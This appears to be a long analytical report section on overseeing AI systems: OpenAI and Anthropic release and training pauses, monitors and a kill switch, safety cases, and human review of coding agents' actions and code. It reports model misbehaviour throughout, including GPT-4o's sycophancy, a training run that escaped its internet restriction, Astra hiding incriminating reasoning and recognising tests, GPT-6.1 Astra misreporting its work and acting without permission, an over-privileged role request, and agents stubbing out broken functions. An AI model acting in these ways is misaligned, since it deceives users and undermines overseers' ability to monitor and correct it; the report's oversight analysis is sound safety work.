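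The company also has to decide who can block a release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which covers the most severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject the recommendations, so the group can't stop a release by itself. A board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, the group's leadership rotates every year. This brings in fresh views, but a chair may soon go back to working for the people whose plans the group assessed.

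### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail a release decision that went wrong. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

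The problem came from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model writes responses, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

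Before launch, the update went through four kinds of review. Automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good. Safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. The small number of users given the new version in an A/B test, which compared their reactions with those of other users, seemed to like it. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, and some of them said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

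OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. The testers did not name it either, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Faced with encouraging figures and a vague doubt, the company launched the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

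Two mechanisms failed. The first was the data mechanism. The tests did not measure sycophancy, and the A/B test could not make up for that because its measures included thumbs-up ratings, which the company had also used to train the model. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers are good for people.

An average can hide harm to a small group, as with the head CT tool's overall sensitivity. Suppose the update raises overall approval from 80 to 82 percent across 100,000 test conversations, 100 of which are with someone in a crisis. Even if all 100 had approved of the old version and disliked the new one, they would lower the average by only a tenth of a percentage point. Some of them might well give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that encouraged a terrible decision.

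The second failure was organisational. OpenAI asked skilled people for their judgement but did not require their doubts to be resolved before launch. When a tester said "it feels off", the company could have tested that doubt by writing 200 prompts in which a user describes a bad plan and counting how often the old and new versions endorsed it. This might have delayed the launch by a few days, but it would have been better than giving every tester a veto, since testers probably also have doubts about updates that turn out well.

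Monitoring and rollback worked much better. By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI had seen that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm quickly and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The full rollback took about 24 hours, but it could not undo the several days of bad advice people had already received.

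OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give spot checks more weight, let volunteers try some models before launch, and publish known limitations even for small updates. These changes address both failures, but OpenAI still decides how much weight to give doubts about a model.

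### Deciding whether training may continue

In 2025, the check before release failed. By 2026, models could cause damage while still inside the company, so checks were also needed before training them or using them internally. The decisions described below followed incidents in which AI agents exceeded the limits their developers had set and, in some cases, reached other organisations' systems.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal use by employees, and external release. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage. OpenAI relies most on isolation and monitoring during research, when it knows least about how the model behaves. It relies more on the model's alignment (its tendency to act as people intend) once the model has wider access. The post says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, which leaves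 some discretion about when it does.

Developers can return a model to training after its use has begun, as a case from July shows. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, it misbehaved in ways that the existing tests had not covered, and OpenAI paused access. Staff wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. They also added a monitor that follows the work as a whole, because steps that look acceptable one at a time can add up to something nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause a session until the user has looked at it.

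To decide whether to restore access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. This is reasonable evidence for limited access under continued monitoring, but it would be weak evidence for a general release because the monitor was tested on failures similar to those it was designed to catch, which made its task easier.

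In August, OpenAI applied the same caution to training. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release, while staff strengthened isolation and monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI also says that the most serious alerts from its monitoring system go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

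Under the August rule, an unresolved doubt stops the work, whereas OpenAI launched GPT-4o despite one. Even when nothing goes wrong, monitoring takes extra computing, which OpenAI estimates at about 20 percent of the amount used to run the monitored models.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at first seemed to see less need for a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that the company said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. On 31 August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

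### An alert that did not stop the run

OpenAI's rule was tested in September, when a model in training got past a restriction on internet access. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run continued until staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI said the run had not stopped automatically as expected, which caused confusion about whether anyone should stop it.

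The reviewer had the information almost at once, so better detection would have made little difference. If the alert counted as the most serious kind, the August rule required a pause within half an hour. The staff seem to have taken the absence of an automatic stop as a sign that the run might be allowed to continue, much as a radiologist may take the absence of a flag as a sign that a scan is clear.

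OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and some other uses of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The Russian outlet The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

In November, OpenAI introduced a central stop mechanism called Control Room. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job receives an identification number, which the software running the model checks before producing output. After a person or monitoring system tells Control Room to stop a job, the model can produce output for it for at most 35 more seconds. If Control Room fails, all requests are refused by default.

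Control Room speeds up only the last step, after a person or a monitor has decided to stop the run. In September, reaching that decision took most of the two and a half hours. Letting a monitor stop a run by itself should help, and the case for automation is stronger here than in a clinic because wrongly stopping a training run wastes time and money but doesn't leave a patient untreated. A person should still decide whether to restart. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results for the system, and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or how many stops were false alarms.

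### What would a safety case have to show?

A developer that pauses work on a model still has to decide what evidence would justify resuming it. One answer is the safety case, which comes from older industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer has to state a claim, divide it into smaller claims and give evidence for each, so a list of passed tests isn't enough.

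For a training run, the main claim might be that the model will not cause serious harm outside the company. It could rest on three smaller claims:

1. The model cannot reach the internet. The evidence would be repeated attempts by security staff and other models to get out.
2. If it does get out, the monitor will notice within minutes. The evidence would be replays of earlier incidents.
3. Once the monitor raises an alert, staff will stop the run before the model can do much damage. The evidence would be timed drills.

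The September run would have contradicted the first and third claims and supported the second. A safety case makes clear which claims failed and what the company has to repair before it resumes, though it can't guarantee that the claims are true. An unannounced drill might also have exposed the confusion over who stops a run, which instead came to light during a real alert.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because new abilities make AI models harder to reason about than aircraft or nuclear plants. The guidelines include manual checks of training data, records that nobody can alter, and an alarm that pauses a run automatically, according to The Indian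 Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or public release.

According to Raj, by November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. Six weeks earlier, the company had said it was still working towards rigorous safety cases, so the approved documents are probably less demanding than those an airline regulator would expect. The requirement's effectiveness depends heavily on who approves the safety cases and whether that person ever rejects one.

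A safety case also has to show that its safeguards don't fail together. In a hypothetical example, alignment, isolation and monitoring each fail in one of every ten dangerous situations. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in 1,000 situations. If alignment and monitoring always fail together, because whatever defeats the alignment tests also defeats the monitor, all three fail once in 100. The release of GPT-6 Astra shows that this concern is realistic.

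### One model released, another held back

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its then-unreleased model Astra, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. The company's Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards during the development of a model at this level, whether or not the company plans to release it. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large training run it had held back. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The company limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

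Part of the evidence came from a test, modelled on the summer's incidents, that gave models very hard tasks and a tempting but forbidden shortcut. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to take the shortcut in 56 percent of tests when it ran without the usual safeguards, while Astra never did.

This is a large improvement if Astra behaves the same way outside the test. The news site Transformer questions whether it does, because OpenAI's own documentation describes Astra as remarkably aware of when it is being evaluated and much harder to monitor than earlier models. Astra can also alter its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. Its test results are weaker evidence of alignment if it behaves well because it recognises the test, and monitoring is less reliable if it hides its reasoning. OpenAI's September guidelines partly address this by recommending that developers measure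 how often a model recognises a test and block the model if the rate exceeds a set limit.

Later in September, OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. She also said it was more likely to proceed with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI planned to train the same underlying model further and use it for later versions.

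Behaviour problems were enough to block this launch, as OpenAI had promised in 2025, although they had not been enough in the GPT-4o case. The company had better evidence this time, because its tests measured the kind of decline that GPT-4o's testers could only sense. It also gave up relatively little by refusing, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier and still had a new flagship to sell.

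### Can developers be trusted to judge themselves?

The people who make these decisions work for companies that earn money when a model is approved. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. The hacking abilities that triggered the company's strictest safeguards are therefore part of what it wants to sell.

The pauses are evidence that safety staff can persuade a company to hold back work. They caused delays and cost money, and they affected large training runs at OpenAI as well as small experiments. But OpenAI decided when each pause began, what condition would end it, and whether that condition had been met. Axios noted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing or pausing some work, but that neither was stopping.

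Published safety policies should make these decisions more predictable. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares several companies' policies and finds that they set conditions for halting development when safeguards are inadequate, but that companies may update them over time. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

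A serious argument for the change is that if the most careful company stops alone, the others carry on, and the most advanced models may end up with developers who take fewer precautions. But if every company adopted the same exception, none would have to pause in a close race, when companies are most tempted to hurry, because none would have a significant lead. Anthropic's pauses in August show that a company may still stop some work without a pledge, but outsiders can no longer hold it to doing so.

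Shared rules could address this problem. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, reports that OpenAI has proposed requiring all leading developers to show adequate safeguards before their models pass agreed levels of ability. The proposal does not specify the first threshold or how a company would pass the check. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. Until such rules exist, outside checks have to work with each company's own limits.

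Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company and see evidence the company would not normally publish. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to using them in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Evaluators could have seen the doubts about GPT-4o before launch and asked why nobody had followed them up. But a voluntary commitment gives them only the access the company agrees to. They can't make the company delay a model, and they can warn the public only if their agreement with the company allows it.

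The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has a similar weakness because it is voluntary. Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord might make it embarrassing for a company to have no auditor, but no court can enforce it against a company that ignores its auditor or leaves.

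Illinois has an audit law, SB 315. Companies can't opt out of it when a competitor catches up, and an auditor with legal backing is harder to refuse than one the company invited. But having to undergo an audit doesn't oblige a company to stop training or releasing a model. A company that sets weak limits for its models and keeps to them may pass a compliance audit. An annual audit also can't stop a training run while it is going wrong.

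Other laws already impose some duties on developers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company assesses and reduces severe risks under California's law on advanced AI and the EU AI Act. The framework applies to released models and, in some cases, to risks from internal use. Whether to continue training therefore still seems to depend mainly on the company's own rules.

An audit could at least show whether a company follows those rules. For the September run, an auditor could ask for the time of the alert, the time a person opened it and the time the run stopped, then compare them with the 30-minute limit. The auditor would need records that the company can't edit afterwards, which OpenAI's own guidelines recommend.

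## Can engineers still review the code and actions of AI agents?

A company decides whether to release a model only occasionally, but an engineer working with an AI agent may have to approve dozens of its actions in a day. Two checks keep people in the loop. A permission prompt makes the agent wait for the engineer's approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Later, in code review, another engineer reads the finished change, submitted as a "pull request", before the team accepts it and "merges" it into the main code.

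Code review dates from a time when people wrote code about as fast as their colleagues could read it. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. In April 2025, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put his company's share at well over 30 percent, and it has probably risen a lot since. Both figures are self-reported, the companies may count differently, and neither figure measures how much of the code a person read carefully.

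### Clicking "approve"

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked by default for permission before running commands or modifying files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), published in March, reported that users approved 93 percent of these prompts. The company describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the share had reached 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Since 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have run by default in auto mode, which replaces most prompts with an automated check.

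If 97 percent of commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 97 percent of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Anthropic therefore also tested this more directly. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command. About 17 percent refused early in a session, compared with about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

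Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, which blocked 937 of them (89 percent). Testers had approved 800 of those. They refused six of the commands that auto mode allowed, so 110 dangerous commands got past both. Adding the testers' refusals to auto mode's would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to only 89.6 percent. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that constant requests for approval don't lead to safe behaviour, but points out that auto mode still missed 11 percent of the commands.

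Anthropic sells the product that did well in this test, and the testers worked in an artificial environment. Engineers might check more carefully if their own database were at risk. The testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been faster, less careful workers from the start, which could explain part of the fall from 17 to 5 percent. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent, so the 89 percent means little without the share of harmless commands that auto mode blocks, which Anthropic's article does not give. But even if real engineers were three times as vigilant as the testers, they would approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

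Many users had stopped relying on the prompts even before auto mode became the default. Anthropic reported that 62 percent of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks turned off.

### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users have moved from being in the loop, where they approve each action, to being on the loop, where they monitor the agent and intervene when needed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic analysis of millions of interactions, in which new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for users with around 750 sessions behind them. Over the same range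 of experience, the share of the agent's turns that users interrupt rises from about 5 to 9 percent.

Anthropic plausibly interprets this as a change of strategy. But someone who has turned off the prompts can correct the agent only by interrupting it, so more interruptions do not necessarily mean closer attention. The interruption also has to come in time. Half of the agent's turns last less than about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. An engineer who checks only at the end of such a turn cannot prevent an early mistake, such as deleting a file.

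Approving a plan is a compromise between these two ways of working. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's Plan Mode lets the user edit and approve the agent's whole plan before the agent carries it out. Users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of individual permission requests, so they probably read the plans. However, a user may reject a plan because they want a different feature, so the rejection rate is weak evidence that users would notice a dangerous step.

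People may also adopt an agent's judgement without realising it. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to carry out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts chose the same option 86 percent of the time. Without the agent's influence, they would have matched its choice about half the time at most. The decisions had more than one reasonable answer, so the analysts were not necessarily wrong. But an engineer who approves an agent's plan may likewise be approving the agent's preferences rather than their own.

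### What happens to code review when output doubles?

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90 percent of pull requests carried the company's "created by AI" label.

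The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company filled most of the gap with automated review, which rose from about 19 to 84 percent of pull requests. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent.

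These percentages apply to very different totals. For every 100 pull requests before the mandate, the figures imply roughly the following:

| | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on more changes than before, so they had not become lazy. But the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

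The usual signs of trouble changed little. He et al. describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91 to 85 percent. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature.

These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If AI had produced many changes that immediately broke the product, engineers would probably have undone more of them. But flat rates can't show that the reviews were good. The merge rate measures how often a team accepts changes, so a reviewer who approved everything unread would have a perfect merge rate. The revert rate leaves out faults that nobody notices and faults that engineers patch instead of undoing the change.

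Suppose that of 1,000 merged changes, engineers revert 20 because they visibly break something, while another 30 contain security holes that nobody finds for a year. If weaker review doubles those 30 to 60, the revert rate is still 2 percent. The head CT tool has the same problem, since its misses count only if someone finds them. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't capture defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain.

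Another, more hopeful explanation is that automated reviewers and tests now catch what people used to catch. We can't tell from the company's records which explanation is right. The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI, with no limits on spending for the tools, and its developers chose when to start using them. He and colleagues cautiously estimate that AI itself raised a developer's output by a factor of 1.46, with wider changes at the company accounting for the rest of the increase.

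*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without signs of AI use throughout the period, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those with such signs. This gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few heavy users of AI account for most of it. Among "fleet operators", who seem to rely most on agents, the review rate fell below 30 percent. It fell less in a fixed set of active projects, from about 50 percent in early 2024 to about 40 percent.

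*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got these changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. This is worrying because such contributors probably know least about what a change might break.

AI does not always reduce scrutiny, though. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments than people's, although agents' pull requests merged faster on average, possibly because they were narrower in scope. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer from first human review to merge than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjustment for size.

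### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the stronger claim that overseeing agents damages the abilities that oversight requires. It is a position paper, so it builds its argument from other people's research. The evidence for its roughly five premises varies a lot.

| Premise | Main evidence cited | Source of the evidence |
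|---|---|---|
| People must supervise agents while they run, because nobody can test every sequence of actions in advance | Agents that deleted files or concealed failures, and the high cost of testing them | Mostly agents |
| This is too much for one person, who has to do their own work, approve steps and follow a fast stream of plans and actions | Accounts of approval fatigue, and a study of experienced developers who assumed that an agent would do what its plan described | Agents |
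| Overloaded people make quick judgements and accept what the system suggests | Research on automation bias and complacency | Mostly older automation and AI tools that give single answers |
| Long use weakens people's skills and their awareness of what is going on | Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation", and later studies of lost skill and of essay writing with chatbots | Older automation and other AI tools, with little on agents |
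| Developers train agents on approvals from tired people, so agents learn to produce work that is easy to approve | Studies of flattery by chatbots | An inference from chatbots |

The claim that oversight degrades the overseer depends mainly on the fourth premise, because the first three could also be true of a job that is merely difficult. There is now some direct evidence that people become less careful within a single session, since Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after many prompts. Evidence of a lasting loss of skill among engineers is much thinner. The closest parallel is the Polish colonoscopy study, which could not establish that AI was the cause.

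The fifth premise is more speculative, and Mitchell and colleagues call this feedback loop "potential". But training on users' thumbs-up ratings seems to have had a similar effect on GPT-4o.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people are expected to authorise. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Experienced users have adapted by interrupting more and approving less, but it is unclear whether this helps them catch more errors.

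Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and records will solve the problem. But they note that explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust, and that no interface can make up for a session that is too long. The mixed results of explanations in medicine support this reply.

The last objection is that people will no longer need to watch agents once developers have aligned them well. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, that current rules still require oversight, and that training on people's preferences can reward the wrong behaviour. This is a convincing argument against removing oversight altogether, but it is less relevant to auto mode, where a separate check screens the agent's commands. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend automated checks for anything that doesn't require judgement.

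### Which actions and changes still need a person?

The remedies all either reserve human attention for where it is most useful or try to keep reviewers alert. Teams can reserve attention by tiering permissions according to risk. For example, a team might let an agent read files and run tests freely, have software check any command that installs a program or uses the internet, and require a named person to approve the deletion of customer data.

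Auto mode works in a similar way. It is designed to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment, and it returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records. Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account, and auto mode's check caught the mismatch. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems customers use).

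The right tier may depend on whose work is at risk. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his own coding but returns to checking each action when the work affects other teams. Cursor, which makes another coding tool, reports that users are interrupted in only about 7 percent of chats under a similar automated check. But when the software wrongly classifies a dangerous action as safe, nobody sees the action before it happens.

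Such errors are less serious when people can undo the agent's actions. An agent can work on a separate copy of the code, and a team can save a snapshot of a database before the agent touches it. A person can then check the result instead of approving every step. However, copies take up storage and time, and if an agent publishes a password, restoring a snapshot will not make it secret again.

Small batches make code easier to review, since a reviewer can follow 60 changed lines much better than 600. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent finish one logical unit of work, then present it all at once. He and colleagues report that the median pull request at their company instead grew from 35 to 61 lines. Smaller batches also have drawbacks, since reviewers have to switch between more of them and a series of sensible small changes can add up to a bad design.

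Independent tests can catch errors without anyone reading the code. They should come from a person or agent that did not write the code, since an agent that misunderstands a task may build the same misunderstanding into its tests. If it misreads the task and applies a discount before tax instead of after, its code and its test will both be wrong in the same way, and the test will pass. But good tests take a long time to write and cover only what their author thought of.

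For critical code, such as the parts that handle payments, passwords or patients' records, a team can require approval from a senior engineer. Suppose 10 percent of changes are critical and each takes half an hour to review. These reviews take five hours a month if the team produces 100 changes and 15.5 hours if it produces 310, and the extra time has to come from the same few people. If they don't have that time, they may sign off without reading, as the insurer's doctors reportedly did. Mitchell and colleagues add that the reviewer should not benefit from the approval, and that companies should drop targets that reward sheer output.

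The remaining remedies are meant to keep reviewers alert and skilled. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular work without AI. If AI makes an engineer 1.46 times as productive, a day without it reduces that day's output by about a third, so one such day in every 20 would reduce total output by only about 1.6 percent. The benefit is uncertain because nobody knows yet how much practice engineers need to keep their skills.

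### Rewriting half a million lines in 11 days

Bun, a popular set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, had 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig and suffered from crashes and memory leaks. The Rust language prevents many such faults because its compiler (the program that turns code into working software) rejects code that contains them. In May 2026, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate the code into Rust. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and Sumner merged the result after 11 days (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*).

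The change added just over a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,000 hours to read it, or roughly a year of full-time work. Sumner read a lot of the code alongside the original, but he mainly supervised by checking the process that produced it.

He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each pattern from Zig to Rust, had it write the results into a guide, and read the guide himself. He then tried the process on three files before running the agents on all 1,448.

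Sumner monitored the agents' output for recurring faults while they worked. When he asked them to make the code compile, they replaced some of the broken functions with empty stand-ins. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He corrected the instructions instead of repairing each case by hand, and told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. He reports that both problems stopped within a few hours. Working over the loop let him prevent the same fault in many files with one correction.

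Two agents reviewed each change without seeing the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and their only job was to find faults. Sumner checked that these reviewers were catching real differences between the old and new code. In one case, they found that the program would free the same memory twice, even though the code had compiled.

Before merging the code, he waited until Bun's entire test suite passed on six platforms. The suite makes more than a million checks on one of them. He also confirmed that the tests were actually running, because a test that an agent has skipped can't fail. He then merged the code but didn't yet release it as a finished version, which left time for 11 rounds of automated security review and for tests that feed the program many unusual inputs.

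The translation introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary step sat inside a check that Rust leaves out of release versions, so it ran during development but not in the program that users would receive. Someone comparing the two versions line by line could easily have missed this, so reading all the code would not have guaranteed a better result.

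Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do the work by hand, while the AI cost around $165,000 at standard prices. His estimate of a year may be low, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years. But Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in making the company's model look good. There is some outside evidence that the new version of Bun is in use. Willison (2026) found signs of it in his own copy of Claude Code, which Sumner says has used it since June.

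The reviewing agents were also copies of the model that wrote the code, so they may have shared some of its blind spots. Sumner could rely on them because he could check the new code against two independent standards: the old program and a test suite that did not depend on the programming language. He also knew the original well enough to judge whether a translation was faithful. An engineer who asks agents to build something new has no old program to compare it with, and would first have to decide the correct behaviour and write tests for it.

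## Does combined oversight work, and how can it be measured?

Sumner could check his agents' translation against the old program and its tests. A hospital has no comparable reference for checking its reviewers, so it may use the override rate instead, which is the share of AI outputs that reviewers reject. Software can calculate this rate automatically, but the rate can be badly misleading.

Two hypothetical wards each receive 1,000 outputs from the same tool, 100 of them wrong, and each ward overrides 100 outputs. We assume that every correct override prevents an error and every mistaken one causes one.

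| | Ward A | Ward B | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 | None |
| Right outputs rejected | 20 of 900 | 90 of 900 | None |
| Final errors | 20 + 20 = 40 | 90 + 90 = 180 | 100 |

Ward A's staff remove more than half of the tool's errors, while ward B's staff nearly double them. Ward B's staff do no better than if they had picked 100 outputs at random, which would include about 10 wrong ones and 90 right ones.

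The wards also differ on two other rates. Reviewers reject 80 percent of wrong outputs in ward A and 10 percent in ward B. They accept 97.8 percent of correct outputs in ward A and 90 percent in ward B. A hospital needs both rates, because a reviewer who rejected everything would score 100 percent on the first.

Review may not help even when reviewers have good rates. Suppose the vendor improves the tool so that only 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and ward A's reviewers keep the same two rates. They now reject 16 wrong outputs and about 22 right ones. That leaves about 26 errors (4 missed and 22 introduced by reviewers), compared with 20 without review. A hospital should therefore repeat the calculation after a major update.

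Schlicker and colleagues suggest that oversight may count as successful if people and AI together either do better than the AI alone or do no worse than people without AI. Meeting only one criterion is a weak result. In the last block of their heart-sound experiment, participants scored 58 percent and the AI scored zero, so they met the first criterion, although they would have done better without the AI. A hospital should aim to meet both, so it needs to measure how its staff perform without the tool, ideally before introducing it.

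### How to measure what reviewers catch

A hospital can estimate what share of wrong AI outputs its reviewers reject by planting known errors in their work. It might add 100 old head CT scans with known diagnoses to the worklist over a year, each with a wrong AI result, and count how many the radiologists correct. If they correct 80, the true rate is probably between 71 and 87 percent. If they corrected 16 of 20, the range would be 58 to 92 percent, too wide to tell a good department from a mediocre one.

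Researchers have planted errors in mammogram ratings, written cases and heart-sound recordings, but only where no patient could be harmed. In live care, a planted error could hurt someone if the reviewer accepted it. Testing reviewers with old scans avoids this danger because no treatment depends on them, as long as a bleed flagged in a test can't trigger an alert to the stroke team. The tests still take up time that staff could spend reading real patients' scans. Staff may also feel that managers are trying to trap them, so the hospital should announce that there will be tests without saying when, and use the results to improve the tool and the training.

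Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the tool's own. To find real errors, the hospital can take a random sample of accepted outputs and have a second clinician judge the same cases without seeing the AI's answer or the first clinician's decision. A sample of 100 accepted outputs would contain about two errors in ward A and ten in ward B. A similar audit of rejected outputs would show how many overrides were mistaken, and together the audits let the hospital estimate both rates.

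Audits take experts' time, and the experts may disagree. They may also find that a patient who has already gone home received the wrong treatment. The hospital then has to contact that patient, so it should decide who will do this before the audit begins.

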